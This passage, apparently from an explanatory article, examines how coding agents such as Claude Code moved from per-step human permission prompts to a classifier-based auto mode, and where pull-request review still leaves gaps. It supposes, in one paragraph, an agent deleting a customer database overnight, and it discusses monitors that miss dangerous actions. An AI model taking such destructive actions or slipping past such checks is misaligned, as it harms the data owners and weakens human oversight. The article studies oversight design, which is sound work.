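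The Gusto engineer who still approves actions by hand works on live systems, where a mistake can do immediate damage, as Knight Capital's faulty installation did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Garner Health's platform engineering manager said that letting employees build their own processes would be "very dangerous" without usage records.

Anthropic chose these companies to promote its product, so we can't tell from them how many others refused auto mode. None says a regulator or auditor required the steps it kept. Article 14 of the EU AI Act would rarely apply to coding agents.

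### From approving commands to reviewing finished code

The permission prompt had become largely a formality before Anthropic stopped using it as the default, a situation close to what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Keeping the prompt would have preserved a long record of human approvals given with little review. Replacing it with a classifier probably made Claude Code safer and more convenient for most users.

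Human attention is more useful at the pull request. The programmer at the manufacturer could read one proposed repair to the order form, with its test results, instead of approving 11 separate steps. She would see how the changes fit together and could reject them before any customer used the new form. Nuro's engineers do something similar when they review the agent's overnight work in the morning.

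Reviewing the finished code doesn't prevent harm the agent does while it works. If the agent deletes the manufacturer's customer database overnight, rejecting its pull request the next morning won't restore the data. The classifier has to stop such actions as they happen, and it will sometimes fail, so there is good reason to keep human approval for live systems, where there are fewer requests and a mistake can do far more damage.

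The pressure that made permission prompts less effective can also affect the later code review. Suppose a team spends 20 hours a week reading 40 pull requests, or half an hour on each. If auto mode increases the number by 25%, to 50, the team must find another five hours or cut its reading time to 24 minutes each. The developers in the Microsoft study were already skimming some of their agents' code in 2025. Anthropic has measured how many dangerous commands people catch, but its August figures don't cover faults in finished code, so they can't show whether the extra pull requests were properly reviewed.

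Programmers can also restore earlier versions of their files, run automatic tests and keep new code away from customers until a colleague has read it, which most office workers can't do with their work. Anthropic's published results apply only to Claude Code, yet the company has since made auto mode the default in most of its other apps for individuals and teams. An email or a payment is harder to withdraw than a proposed code change. If the manufacturer dropped approval of individual invoices, it would need its own equivalent of the pull request, such as holding the day's payments until a clerk had read through the list.
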